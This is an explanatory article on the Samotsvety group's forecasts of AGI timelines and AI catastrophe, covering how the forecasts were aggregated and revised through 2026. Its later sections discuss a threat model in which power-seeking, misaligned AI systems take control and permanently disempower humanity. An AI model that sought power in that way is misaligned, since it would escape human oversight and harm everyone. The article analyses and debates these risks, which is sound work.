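# The Samotsvety forecasters on AGI timelines and AI catastrophe

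## The forecasting group and its September 2022 forecasts

Samotsvety Forecasting is a small group of people who estimate the probability of future events, partly for fun and partly for money. It became known through online tournaments, where entrants give probabilities on short-run questions and organisers score them once the outcomes are known. On 9 September 2022 the group published five probabilities, combined from the estimates of eleven members, on how soon artificial intelligence (AI) would transform the world and how likely it was to end in catastrophe. These included a 32% chance that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches humans across most mental work, would arrive within twenty years, and a 25% chance that AI systems would take control from humanity by 2100.

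Many people had guessed at such numbers before, but Samotsvety's have drawn attention mainly because its members had a scored record of being right about other things. The meaning of the numbers depends on who answered, exactly what they were asked, and how eleven opinions, some very far apart, were combined into one percentage. The headline figures leave out these details.

### The team and its record

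Misha Yagudin, Nuño Sempere and Eli Lifland began as a team on CSET-Foretell (later INFER), a forecasting platform that a Georgetown University research centre launched in 2020. The platform ranked teams by relative Brier score. A Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it did not. A 90% forecast therefore scores 0.01 if the event occurs and 0.81 if it does not. The relative score adds up the differences between a team's scores and other forecasters' scores on the same questions, so zero is about typical and more negative scores are better.

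Samotsvety reports that the team came first in 2020 with a score of −0.912, against −0.062 for the runner-up. In 2021 it won again with −3.259, against −0.889 for the second-best team and −0.267 for a comparison group labelled "Pro Forecasters". The blogger Scott Alexander, whose praise Samotsvety reproduces on its front page, called the margin "absolutely obscene".

Those scores, though, belong to only three of the eleven people who forecast on AI. The other eight joined later. The founders invited forecasters with strong records and sensible comments, mostly from the public site Good Judgment Open and a few from the platforms INFER and Metaculus. Some strong forecasters also joined through personal contacts. Lifland acknowledged that this tilted the group towards effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Many people in the movement rank AI among the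 greatest dangers.

The newcomers also have respectable records. Eight of the eleven list a Brier score from Good Judgment Open in their profiles, and all eight scores are between 63% and 79% of the median error on the site. By May 2023, four of them (Tolga Bilge, Juan Cambeiro, Jared Leibowich and Jonathan Mann) had earned the title of superforecaster, which the company Good Judgment gives to people with unusually accurate forecasts. The common description of Samotsvety as a team of superforecasters is thus only partly right. Nobody has yet scored a forecaster on questions about AI decades ahead, so it is unclear how far any of these records carries over to them.

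About five of the eleven had some background in AI. Alex Lyzhov was a doctoral student in machine learning at New York University. Lifland had researched how to make AI models resistant to inputs designed to fool them as an undergraduate, then worked at Ought, an organisation applying AI to open-ended reasoning. Over a few weekly meetings, members went section by section through Carlsmith's case for worry in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), a long report for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. Most had at least read it, while those short of time skimmed it or watched a recorded talk. This was more preparation than most people do before estimating the chance of a catastrophe, but all the members prepared with the same material.

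### Two questions from a reader, three from a funder

The forecasts began with a passing remark in a book review. In 2022 Lifland reviewed *What We Owe the Future*, the philosopher William MacAskill's book on why the far future should matter to us, and argued that it understated the danger from AI. He mentioned that he had expected a lot of scepticism when Samotsvety discussed Carlsmith's report, but almost everyone seemed to give at least a 5% chance that power-seeking AI would disempower humanity by 2070, and many gave at least 10%. A reader, Peter Wildeford, asked whether the group could supply proper figures on AI takeover and on timing, which led to two of the five questions.

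The other three questions came from the FTX Foundation, the charitable arm of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. Two weeks after Samotsvety's forecasts appeared, the foundation's Future Fund offered prizes of up to $1.5 million for work that would change its own probabilities on much the same questions. Nick Beckstead wrote in the announcement that better answers could redirect hundreds of millions of dollars in grants. FTX went bankrupt before the contest closed. Lifland put all five questions to the members in one round of surveys.

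Because the questions had two origins, they also use two vocabularies, and it is easy to misread the results by mixing them up.

The reader's timing question was about transformative AI (TAI). Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, defined this as AI that brings on a transition comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution, or a bigger one. The test is the effect on the world. An AI that did brilliant science and could not run a restaurant might qualify. Karnofsky also gave a more concrete version with three ways to pass:

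- AI that could do, unaided, all the work of the scientists behind a technology that drives such a transition;
- AI that could do the tasks making up most full-time jobs, or more than half of world wages, at roughly what humans cost;
- surveillance, autonomous weapons or another AI-centred technology that becomes the main driver of the transition itself.

The machines relevant to takeover are what Carlsmith calls APS systems, short for advanced, planning and strategically aware. They outperform the best humans at some tasks that confer real power, such as research, military strategy or persuasion. They make and carry out plans using a model of the world that is accurate enough to represent what gaining power over humans would achieve. A misaligned takeover happens when AI systems pursuing goals their makers did not intend permanently disempower humanity.

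The FTX Foundation asked about AGI but used an unusual definition. Beckstead describes a hypothetical world in which, for any job a human can do, some computer program can do it for $25 an hour or less. Under this definition, AGI arrives when AI systems cause a transformation as profound as the one that world would see, even if they can't do every job. "AGI" in the 2022 forecasts is therefore closer to TAI than to a machine that passes a list of human-level tests, and it differs from "AGI" in the group's January 2023 update.

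The foundation's wording also counts AI that causes human extinction, or drastically limits humanity's potential, as AGI, even if economic growth never takes off. A system that killed everyone without first transforming the economy would therefore count as both AGI and a catastrophe. This clause can only raise the probability of catastrophe given AGI, though probably by just a little.

Carlsmith, following the philosopher Toby Ord, defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Extinction is the clearest case, but a permanent collapse or tyranny could also count. The foundation's question covered any such catastrophe caused by AI, including one in which AI systems do exactly what their owners tell them. Lifland said that routes other than misaligned takeover affected his own answer, and he guessed that they affected several colleagues' answers, though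 he gave misaligned takeover most of the weight.

The last difference is whether the forecasts account for an earlier catastrophe. For Wildeford's two questions, members had to assume that no catastrophe would occur before APS-AI in one case and before TAI in the other. Those forecasts therefore exclude scenarios such as a nuclear war in 2040 that ends AI research. In the foundation's two questions about when AGI arrives, such a war would be one of the ways AGI could fail to appear.

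### The five answers

Samotsvety's published results are below. "All eleven" is the aggregate, a single probability computed from everyone's forecasts. "The five" is the aggregate for only the members who were not highly engaged in effective altruism before they joined. The range runs from the lowest to the highest individual forecast.

| Question | Condition | All eleven | The five | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
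| Misaligned AI takeover by 2100 | No catastrophe before APS-AI | 25% | 14% | 3–91.5% |
| TAI by 2100 | No catastrophe before TAI | 81% | 86% | 45–99.5% |
| Existential catastrophe from AI | AGI by 2070 | 38% | 23% | 4–98% |
| AGI within 20 years | None | 32% | 26% | 10–70% |
| AGI by 2100 | None | 73% | 77% | 45–80% |

The 25% and 38% estimates are fairly consistent. The 25% includes the chance that sufficiently powerful AI is not developed this century, whereas the 38% assumes AGI by 2070. Dividing the 25% takeover risk by the 81% chance of TAI gives a risk of about 31% once the technology exists. This figure is very rough, because TAI and APS-AI are different things and aggregates do not strictly obey the rules for dividing probabilities. The foundation's question also covers more kinds of catastrophe and sets no deadline for them, so one would expect a somewhat higher figure.

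The two rows for 2100 are harder to reconcile. One forecaster gave TAI a 99.5% chance by 2100, but none gave AGI more than 80%, even though the foundation's definition of AGI is very close to TAI. Perhaps that forecaster saw a chance of about one in five that some other disaster would come first, or read the AGI definition as much stricter. Either way, the highest answers differ by nearly twenty points on two questions that most readers would take to be the same, which is a reason not to rely on the exact figures.

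Lifland computed the separate aggregate for the five forecasters with weaker ties to effective altruism to see whether the group's ties to the movement were driving the results. To some extent they may have been. The five put the probability of takeover at 14%, a bit over half the full group's figure, and the probability of catastrophe given AGI at 23%, compared with the full group's 38%. But they thought both TAI and AGI by 2100 were more likely than the full group did, and gave a lower probability only for the next twenty years.

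This is still a weak check. Most of the five had barely engaged with effective altruism before joining, but one already shared its aims without taking part, and several had become more involved since. They had also sat in on the group's discussions of Carlsmith's report. Five is also a very small sample, and the aggregation method effectively makes it smaller.

### How eleven forecasts became one

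For each question, Lifland dropped the highest and the lowest forecast, then took the geometric mean of the remaining odds. Samotsvety notes that it had trimmed forecasts the same way in March of that year, when eight people estimated the risk of dying in a nuclear explosion in London. Trimming leaves nine forecasts from the eleven forecasters and three from the five, so if Lifland followed his stated rule in both columns, each figure for the five combines three people's forecasts.

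The second step needs some arithmetic. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen: a probability of 20% is odds of 0.2/0.8, or 0.25. To pool *n* forecasts p₁, …, pₙ, convert each one to odds, multiply the odds together, take the *n*-th root, and convert the result back:

o = [p₁/(1 − p₁) × … × pₙ/(1 − pₙ)]^(1/n), and the pooled probability is o/(1 + o).

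Averaging the logarithms of the odds comes to the same thing.

Take three invented forecasters who put the chance of a takeover at 3%, 20% and 91.5%. Their odds are about 0.031, 0.25 and 10.8. The product is 0.083, its cube root is 0.44, and 0.44/1.44 gives a pooled probability of about 30%. The plain average of the three percentages is about 38%. (Lifland's trimming, applied to so small a group, would leave only the 20%.)

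If the most optimistic of the three forecasts fell from 3% to 0.3%, the plain average would drop only from 38% to 37%, but the geometric mean of odds would drop from 30% to 17%. The geometric mean changes more because it depends on the ratio between the old and new odds, which is about tenfold here, while the plain average depends on the difference of 2.7 points.

The gap between aggregation methods can be just as wide with real forecasts. Lifland did not publish the eleven individual answers from 2022, but a later survey of possible disasters provides an example. Samotsvety (2024) asked members how likely AI was to cause more than a million deaths in any one of the next ten years. Six of them answered 1%, 2%, 10%, 16%, 35% and 40%. The published aggregate was 9.7%, the geometric mean of their odds with no answers excluded. The plain average would have been 17.3%, nearly double.

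There is a decent case for the odds method. It gives substantial weight to confident forecasts, which is right if the confident forecasters know something. It also handles evidence consistently. If a new finding should double everyone's odds, it doubles the pooled odds too, so the result is the same whether the forecasters update before or after pooling. Plain averages do not generally have this property.

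The case against the geometric mean of odds is strongest when forecasters hold rival views of the world and nobody can tell which is correct. Suppose one view implies a 90% chance of disaster, the other implies 1%, and the two are equally likely to be right. The chance of disaster is then the plain average, 45.5%, but the geometric mean of odds gives 23%. Disagreements about AI seem at least partly like this, so anyone deciding how much to spend on preventing a catastrophe might reasonably prefer the plain average.

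Pooling odds tends to give a lower answer than averaging when most forecasts are below one half, and a higher answer when most are above it. The 25% takeover figure in the 2022 table is therefore probably lower than a plain average of the same nine forecasts, and the 81% TAI figure is probably higher. Trimming also affects the takeover figure, because it removed the 91.5% and 3% forecasts before pooling.

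None of this explains why one member said 3% and another 91.5%. They may have disagreed about how hard such systems are to control, whether people would react in time to early failures, or whether the systems would be built at all. The forecasters did not have time to write up their rationales, so Lifland gave none for the group and pointed readers to his book review for his own reasoning.

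## The January 2023 update and the reasons for expecting AGI sooner

Four months later the group did give some shared reasons, along with earlier dates. The research organisation Epoch AI had asked Samotsvety to update its timelines for a review of forecasts of advanced AI. Members met on 21 January 2023, and three days later Yagudin, Mann and Sempere (2023) published forecasts from eight people in *Update to Samotsvety AGI timelines*. On average, the forecasters gave AGI a 31% chance of arriving by 2030, and their dates for a 50% chance averaged 2041. This time they forecast only the arrival of AGI, not the risk of catastrophe.

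### A Turing test, read "in spirit"

Samotsvety (2023) replaced the FTX Foundation's economic definition of AGI with one adapted from the forecasting site Metaculus. Under the new definition, AGI arrives when someone develops a system that can pass an adversarial Turing test. In a Turing test, judges converse with a machine and with people and try to tell which is which. The test is adversarial if the judges make an honest effort to expose the machine and the people make an honest effort to prove they are human.

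The AI competes against humans who answer general and specialist knowledge questions better than 95% of the population and can consult experts on various topics. It passes if at least half the judges rate it as more human than at least a third of these people. With ten judges and nine human participants, for example, at least five judges would each have to rank the AI above three or more of the humans.

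The members knew the definition was awkward, since a machine could do a great deal of valuable work and still be identifiable as a machine in conversation. They therefore told forecasters to read it "in spirit" and ignore annoying edge cases.

In the comments, a reader called aogara objected that the test can be a poor guide to an AI's economic effect and danger, the two things people mostly want AGI forecasts for. An AI might transform the economy, or become able to overpower humanity, while judges could still tell it from a human. Another might pass and change little, because regulators restrict it or because it costs more than the workers it would replace. An AI that passed might also pose no great threat, if it had no goals of its own or too little power to pursue them. aogara would have preferred forecasts of economic growth, of catastrophe itself, or of the first year in which world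 energy use exceeds 130% of its level in every earlier year.

Yagudin agreed and said the "in spirit" instruction was there to keep the forecasts from depending on edge cases. Sempere added that GDP is a bad measure too, because it misses much of the value of something like Wikipedia. aogara thought the reply was fair but still felt that people treat AGI as one thing when the abilities involved may arrive at different times.

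Later events have supported that worry. Todd (2026) notes in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that by October 2026 AI had solved hundreds of important open problems in mathematics but had not yet had large effects on GDP and employment. The spirit of the definition doesn't settle whether such a world is close to AGI.

### The eight forecasts

The first three columns of figures give each person's probability of AGI by the year in the heading. The last three give the years by which they thought AGI had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of arriving.

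| Forecaster | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 | 10% | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | 39% | 75% | 78% | 2028 | 2034 | never |
| F3 | 28% | 70% | 87% | 2027 | 2039 | 2120 |
| F4 | 26% | 58% | 93% | 2025 | 2039 | 2088 |
| F5 | 35% | 73% | 91% | 2025 | 2037 | 2075 |
| F6 | 40% | 65% | 80% | 2025 | 2035 | never |
| F7 | 33% | 65% | 80% | 2026 | 2037 | 2250 |
| F8 | 20% | 50% | 70% | 2026 | 2050 | 2200 |
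| F9 | 23% | 44% | 67% | 2026 | 2060 | 2250 |
| **Mean** | 31% | 63% | 81% | 2026 | 2041 | 2164 |

Six of the eight forecasters put the year by which AGI is 50% likely between 2034 and 2039. The other two gave later years, which raise the average to 2041. The median is 2038.

The 2164 date is less informative than it seems because it averages only six forecasters' answers, which run from 2075 to 2250. It leaves out F1 and F6, who never reach 90% because they gave AGI only an 80–90% chance of ever arriving. Both thought another catastrophe might permanently prevent it, and F6 added that more advanced AI would itself raise the risk of such a catastrophe, for instance if militaries used it in nuclear command and control.

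Some of the individual answers are also a bit rough. F1 gave a 10% chance of AGI by 2028 and 39% by 2030, a rise of 29 percentage points in two years.

In a footnote, the forecasters said their 2030 figure depended a lot on whether China would blockade or invade Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips. They considered AGI by 2030 "roughly 20% more likely" without such a conflict, though they called this estimate highly uncertain. It presumably means about 37% instead of 31%. If so, they implicitly gave a conflict at least about a one in six chance. That chance would bring 37% down to 31% if a conflict made AGI by 2030 impossible, and it would have to be higher if AGI could still arrive despite one.

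### How much did the forecasts change?

In September 2022, Samotsvety gave AGI a 32% chance of arriving by late 2042. In January 2023, it gave about 50% for roughly the same date, which more than doubled the odds. Its new forecast for 2030 was about the same as its September forecast for 2042. The end-of-century forecast rose less, from 73% to 81%. Samotsvety described the September figures as "a bit lower" than the new ones, which is fair for the end of the century but understates the change over the next twenty years. Epoch AI's description of the new timelines as "significantly shorter" seems better.

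Some of this shift may come from a new definition of AGI rather than a change of mind. Under the 2022 definition, AGI arrived only once AI had transformed the world about as profoundly as cheap machine labour for every job would. Under the 2023 definition, it arrives when somebody builds a capable enough system, which could be years before companies reorganise around it. Removing that lag would raise the probability of AGI by 2042 a lot and the probability by 2100 hardly at all, which matches the published figures. But expecting faster progress would produce the same pattern. The new definition could also have pushed the dates later, if the forecasters thought expert judges would still be able to tell machines from humans long after the economy had changed. The published figures aren't enough to separate these effects.

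The line-up also changed a little, with eight people forecasting instead of eleven. Two of the 2022 forecasters, Cambeiro and Lyzhov, are not among the ten people thanked for taking part in January. The group described the two sets of forecasters as very similar. Averaging with the geometric mean of odds instead makes almost no difference, giving 30%, 63% and 82%.

### From base rates to year-by-year reasoning

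The first reason Samotsvety gave was that its members had had more time to work through arguments and counterarguments, including those about how much to worry that they were hearing a biased selection.

The second was a change of method. The group as a whole now relied more on imagining how AI would progress in each coming year and on estimating how likely a slowdown or a war over Taiwan was. Some members still gave substantial weight to base rates, which are estimates based on how often something has happened before.

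Laplace's rule, one of the methods the group mentioned, shows what a pure base rate gives. If something has failed to happen in *n* years running, and nobody knows anything else about it, the rule gives it a chance of 1/(*n* + 2) of happening next year. The chance that it fails to happen for *m* more years is then

(n + 1)/(n + 2) × (n + 2)/(n + 3) × … × (n + m)/(n + m + 1) = (n + 1)/(n + m + 1),

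because the neighbouring terms cancel. The chance that it happens at least once in those *m* years is therefore m/(n + m + 1).

Artificial intelligence became a research field in 1956, so by the end of 2022 it had gone 67 years without AGI. The rule therefore gives a probability of 8/76, or about 10%, that AGI arrives by the end of 2030, and 20/88, or 23%, that it arrives by the end of 2042. These calculations are only illustrative, since the group published none of its own.

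The rule is obviously flawed, because it implies that someone in 1956 should have expected a 50% chance of AGI within a year. Tom Davidson's "semi-informative priors", which Epoch AI rated as the best model of this kind, start from lower probabilities and compare different ways of counting attempts, such as by year or by researcher-year. A base rate can make a forecaster more cautious, but the results also depend heavily on the starting date. Laplace's rule applied from 2012, around when deep learning took off, would give a 40% chance by 2030, which matches the highest estimate among the eight forecasters.

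Epoch AI thought the move away from base rates was a large factor in the group's shorter timelines, but a comparison with the models in its review shows that this can't be the whole explanation. The third row comes from Ajeya Cotra's "biological anchors", a model that estimates how much computation AGI would need and when developers could afford it.

| Method | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
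| Laplace's rule from 1956 | 10% | 29% | 53% |
| Davidson's semi-informative priors | 6% | 11% | 20% |
| Cotra's biological anchors | 8% | 47% | 78% |
| Samotsvety, January 2023 (mean) | 31% | 63% | 81% |

The group's probability of AGI by 2100 was close to that of Cotra's model, but its probability for 2030 was almost four times as high. None of the five formal models that Epoch AI reviewed went above 8% for 2030, so the members must have had reasons outside the models for expecting AGI so soon. Epoch AI suggested that most forecasters who relied on judgement were reacting to recent progress in machine learning.

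The group's remaining reasons fit that explanation. Members had spent a lot of time using the newest systems and had watched other people build new applications on them. ChatGPT was seven weeks old when they met. They also mentioned that Microsoft was in talks to invest billions more in OpenAI. The investment was decent evidence that developers would be able to afford much larger models, but not much evidence of how far those models were from AGI. The value of hands-on use is harder to judge, because it gave members information that a base rate leaves out but may also have led them to overrate whatever had just impressed them.

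A record of short-term AI predictions would have helped readers decide between those two readings. When a commenter asked for one, Yagudin said he had written down some "soft expectations" for the next generation of language models and had encouraged others in the group to do the same, but he did not plan to share his on the forum.

### Lifland's argument for this century

Lifland (2022) gave the fullest reasoning on timelines of any single member in *My take on What We Owe the Future*. He put the chance of TAI by 2100 at about 80% if no catastrophe came first, and worked out that MacAskill's book implied only about 33%.

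Lifland began with the most demanding version of Cotra's model, the evolution anchor. It assumes that developers would in effect have to repeat natural selection, using as much computation as all the animals in history performed, or up to about 10^52 operations. Even on this assumption, Cotra's report gives a 50% chance of TAI by 2100, after accounting for forecasts of cheaper hardware, better algorithms and bigger budgets. Engineers would presumably find something more efficient than evolution, so Lifland treated 50% as a soft lower bound. He put limited weight on the report because every method of forecasting AI has serious problems. The bound also assumes that enough computation will eventually produce TAI, which is a large part of what sceptics dispute.

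He also argued that AI had already begun to speed up AI research. Nvidia used it to help design chips, and language models made Google's programmers slightly more productive. Better models should speed up research more, which should lead to still better models. Lifland suspected that AI research might be easier to automate than many other kinds of work, because humans did not evolve to be good at it. In 2022 the effect was small and the argument was mostly about the future, but this argument has since become the main basis for his forecasts.

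He also considered other people's forecasts. Most reviewers of Carlsmith's report thought APS-AI was more likely than not by 2070, including some who saw little danger in it. Karnofsky put the chance of TAI by 2100 at about 67%, and Lifland believed that almost everyone else close to being an expert on AI timelines expected it sooner. He admitted there were selection effects. People who already think AGI is near have more reason to spend years studying when it will come, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

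Lifland said he could imagine ending up anywhere between 60% and 90%. In the same essay he gave TAI a 10–15% chance within ten years. Four months later, all eight forecasters gave AGI at least a 20% chance by 2030. The definitions of TAI and AGI differ, but the gap again suggests that near-term estimates rose a lot.

### Why some sources quote 28%

Readers may also find Samotsvety's 2030 forecast quoted as 28%. That figure comes from David Atkinson, who reanalysed the eight forecasts for Epoch AI's review. He fitted a smooth curve, a gamma distribution, to each person's answers and combined the curves using the geometric mean of odds. This gave 28% by 2030, 59% by 2050 and 89% by 2100, with even odds in 2043. (Epoch AI prints the middle figure as 60%.)

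The refit makes the forecasts easier to compare with others, but it changes them in places. A gamma curve always approaches 100%, so it cannot represent the possibility that AGI never arrives. That is probably why the refit reaches 90% in 2104, sixty years before the group's average does. It also reaches 10% in 2024, a year earlier than any of the eight forecasters did.

Epoch AI's staff then weighted the forecasts in their review by how likely they thought each forecaster was to be well calibrated on this question. Samotsvety received 0.40, the largest weight among the judgement-based forecasts, ahead of Metaculus at 0.23. The weights were based on the staff's trust in the forecasters, not on measured accuracy. The two groups were also on friendly terms. Samotsvety's forecasters called Epoch AI's staff their colleagues, and Yagudin commented on the review.

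*Shrinking AGI timelines*, a survey of expert forecasts by the careers charity 80,000 Hours, also uses the refitted number, listing Samotsvety's forecast as about a 28% chance of AGI by 2030. A table in the survey wrongly gives Samotsvety the same definition of AGI as the main Metaculus question, which has four conditions, including skill with robots. Samotsvety's January 2023 definition doesn't include robotics, so the two forecasts are less comparable than they appear in the table.

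### The timelines in December 2026

The 2030 forecast has not yet resolved, and the group does not seem to have replaced it. The list of posts on Samotsvety's website includes no AGI timeline after January 2023, and its last entry is the October 2024 survey of possible disasters.

The group's average date for a 10% chance of AGI was 2026, which has almost passed. Someone who had accepted the group's numbers, and had since learned only that AGI did not arrive by the end of 2026, would now put the chance of AGI by 2030 at (31 − 10)/(100 − 10), or about 23%. Forecasters have learned much more than that, and many of them now expect AGI sooner than they did before.

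At some point after mid-May 2026, the median Metaculus forecast for the first general AI system was November 2030, and the middle half of the forecast ran from March 2028 to October 2036. In February the median had been 2033. To count, a system must meet several conditions, including passing a two-hour adversarial Turing test. The question also requires robotics, which makes it stricter than Samotsvety's definition of AGI in at least one respect.

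Lifland's forecasts have moved further. He now works at the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, and co-wrote its scenario *AI 2027*, in which AI becomes superhuman in 2027. In the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, he explained that he and his co-authors had seen 2027 as about the most likely single year, a weaker claim than expecting superhuman AI by then. At the start of 2026, his own median for AI that beats top experts at virtually every task was 2035. In April, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) brought his median for the automation of coding forward by roughly a year and a half. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) shortened their timelines only slightly.

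The big change came on 10 November, when METR, which measures AI capabilities, estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress at about twice its historical rate and guessed that AI itself caused around 80% of the current acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) took this to mean that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even in their most aggressive model, the chance of such a speed-up by November had been below 4%.

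All of the authors now think a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027. An AI company would then prefer having only its automated researchers to having the best human researchers in the world without AI. The authors also give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. That second milestone is closer to what Samotsvety meant by AGI in 2023, and probably harder to reach. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development much.

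This is a lot to conclude mainly from one report about one company. The authors published quickly, warned that their modelling might contain errors, and had not worked out why their earlier model was wrong. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz agreed with the direction of the change but worried that some people were overreacting. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), he put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, but said that without a slowdown he would be surprised not to see something close to one by the end of 2028.

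Other forecasters still expect a long wait for AGI. *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (Lee, 2026) reports that LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute's panel of experts and superforecasters, gave a median date of 2050 in a survey that closed in May 2026. LEAP defines AGI as AI that outperforms the top tenth of experts at 90% of non-physical work, at no more than five times the human cost.

The survey came before the METR report, and the panel's recent record on AI suggests that 2050 may be too late. Todd, who joined the panel in August 2025, predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. Most panellists expected a lower score, but AI had reached 94% by September 2026. Mathematics may be a special case, though, because proofs are much easier to check than most of the office work in the panel's definition.

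## Why members disagreed about the risk of catastrophe

Samotsvety's members disagreed widely about how dangerous AGI would be. Their aggregate forecast gave a 25% chance of a misaligned AI takeover by 2100, but individual answers ranged from 3% to 91.5%, and the group published no joint rationale. Two of the founders wrote up their own views. Lifland put the risk at about 35% in September 2022. Sempere (2023), in *My highly personal skepticism braindump on existential risk from artificial intelligence*, put it at about 10%, one day before the group published the timelines update he had co-written. Neither founder's view represents the group's, and nobody seems to have publicly explained the most extreme answers.

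Both founders were responding to Carlsmith's report, which the group had read and discussed. In that discussion, almost every member seemed to put the probability of disempowerment by 2070 at 5% or higher, but even this agreement may mean less than it seems to. A commenter on Sempere's post suspected that people say 5% when they mean that they can't rule something out. The commenter argued that so much uncertainty should also produce some estimates of 0.1% or 0.001%, but that hardly anyone gives them.

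### Lifland's route to 35%

Carlsmith breaks the path to catastrophe into six steps. Each step's probability assumes the earlier steps have happened, so multiplying the six probabilities gives the chance of the whole sequence. Lifland moved the deadline from 2070 to 2100 and used his own probabilities.

| Step | What has to happen | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| Timelines | Building APS-AI becomes possible and affordable | 80% |
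| Incentives | There are strong incentives to build and deploy it | 85% |
| Alignment difficulty | APS-AI that doesn't seek power in unintended ways is much harder to build than APS-AI that does but looks attractive to deploy | 75% |
| High-impact failures | Some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways and together do more than $1 trillion of damage | 90% |
| Disempowerment | Some of this power-seeking permanently disempowers all of humanity | 80% |
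| Catastrophe | The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

0.80 × 0.85 × 0.75 × 0.90 × 0.80 × 0.95 ≈ 0.35

The 80% for timelines is the same as his figure for TAI, because he doubted that switching to APS-AI changed much. On incentives, he expected systems that plan and understand the world to be much more useful than systems that don't, and saw only reasons for that advantage to grow. Daniel Kokotajlo, who reviewed Carlsmith's report and later became the lead author of *AI 2027*, had pressed the same point. He imagined someone in 1960 refusing to be confident that computers would be useful in war, on the grounds that experts had once disagreed about battleships and aircraft carriers. Some forecasts are hard and others are easy, and Kokotajlo thought this was an easy one. (Lifland still gave the step only 85%.)

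Lifland thought alignment would be difficult mainly because controlling an agent much more capable than yourself feels very hard. He liked the analogy of a child who has to hire an adult to run the child's company. He saw little hope in existing techniques and somewhat more in using weaker AI to automate some alignment research. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has warned about advanced AI since the 2000s, argued in his own review that a dangerous system might not even need to look very good, because developers under pressure would persuade themselves that things were fine.

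Lifland thought high-impact failures would be close to inevitable once companies were deploying misaligned systems. He reasoned that if alignment is hard for one developer, it is probably hard for the others too, so if one misaligned system was deployed, many would be. These systems would grow smarter and more numerous even if everyone was careful at first. Like Soares, he argued that few systems would be able to do a trillion dollars of damage but unable to kill everyone. He saw some hope in the possibility that a huge early disaster would alert people to the danger, or that killing everyone would turn out to be really hard.

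The last step is a judgement about values. MacAskill had written that AI agents would carry on civilisation after a takeover, and that how good that civilisation would be was an open question. Lifland was at least 95% sure it would be bad, because he thought most possible sets of values, if pursued by something very powerful, would lead to a future with almost nothing humans care about.

Several of these reasons are intuitions stated in a sentence or two, and Lifland didn't claim they were more than that. He could imagine settling anywhere between 10% and 90% after more thought, a range that just included Sempere's estimate. But he was 90% confident that MacAskill's figure of 3% was too low.

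Carlsmith originally estimated a 5% risk of catastrophe by 2070, and had raised it to more than 10% by May 2022. Lifland multiplied his probabilities for each step and got 30% for the same deadline. Timelines don't explain the gap, since both gave 65% to the first step, that the technology would become feasible by 2070. *AI Probability Trees* quotes Carlsmith as basing his 65% on his own forecast of AI progress, informed by Open Philanthropy's research and by expert opinion. Dividing out the first step leaves about 8% for the other five steps in Carlsmith's original estimate and 46% in Lifland's, roughly a sixfold difference.

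### Does multiplying the steps give too low an answer?

Lifland suspected that Carlsmith's method pushes people towards low numbers, partly because very high probabilities feel overconfident, a point Soares had also raised. If the right probability for each of six steps were 95%, the chance of catastrophe would be 74%. A forecaster who lowered each estimate to 85% would get 38%.

Lifland also thought Carlsmith's steps make readers picture one AI system, or a few, and ask whether it will take over. But safety requires a lasting state of the world in which no one deploys a system that disempowers humanity, which is more demanding than keeping a few systems from taking over. He compared this state to a "win condition" in strategy board games, a position from which a player can be fairly confident of winning. For AI, such a position might combine an agreement among the major developers to slow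 down, safe systems that police dangerous ones, and a great deal of alignment research. Someone who asks how likely humanity is to reach that position may be more worried than someone who multiplies the probabilities of Carlsmith's steps.

The number of actors can matter a lot. Suppose that ten developers each have a 10% chance of releasing a system that takes over. If their chances are independent, the probability that at least one does so is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%. If they all succeed or fail together, because the same safety technique works for everyone or for no one, the probability is still 10%. Lifland's argument about high-impact failures relied on alignment being about as hard for one developer as for another. That implies a probability between the two figures, which somewhat weakens his point about many actors.

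Carlsmith replied that win conditions in general were too broad a subject for his report. Covering them would mean estimating the chances of people misusing well-behaved AI, of a merely mediocre future, and of every existential risk unrelated to AI. He accepted that it was important to reach a state in which nobody deploys a disempowering system, and that the report could perhaps have emphasized this more. Lifland agreed that non-AI risks were out of scope, but thought that even someone concerned only with obvious catastrophes needed to know which states would be stable. By the end they disagreed little about the logic.

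Sempere, by contrast, saw two possible explanations for the low numbers. Breaking a catastrophe into steps may bias people's estimates downwards, or the catastrophe may really need several separate things to go wrong. For example, an AI could cause a great disaster without causing human extinction. He thought the principled response was to give both explanations some weight, and leaned towards the second. He felt pressure in his social circle to treat Soares's criticism as having settled the matter.

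Soares preferred to list the things that must all go right to avoid catastrophe instead. In one version of the list, humanity is doomed if it has less than twenty years to prepare for AGI, if alignment isn't pretty easy, or if the research culture isn't competent and alert to the problem. Violet Hour, a user of the Effective Altruism Forum, pointed out that each item needs its own argument. For example, showing that a short preparation time would very likely be fatal by itself also takes several steps.

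Rob Bensinger, who worked on research communications at MIRI, conceded some points to Sempere in the forum's comments. He thought Soares's arguments were good, but that it was too strong to say they had "debunked" the idea that an AI catastrophe needs several things to go wrong. He thought Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, had debunked a more general idea, that multi-stage reasoning is reliable even without strong prior grounds for thinking that a scenario needs every stage. He agreed that whether AI risk needs many failures or only one is a question about the actual problem, which nobody should settle in advance.

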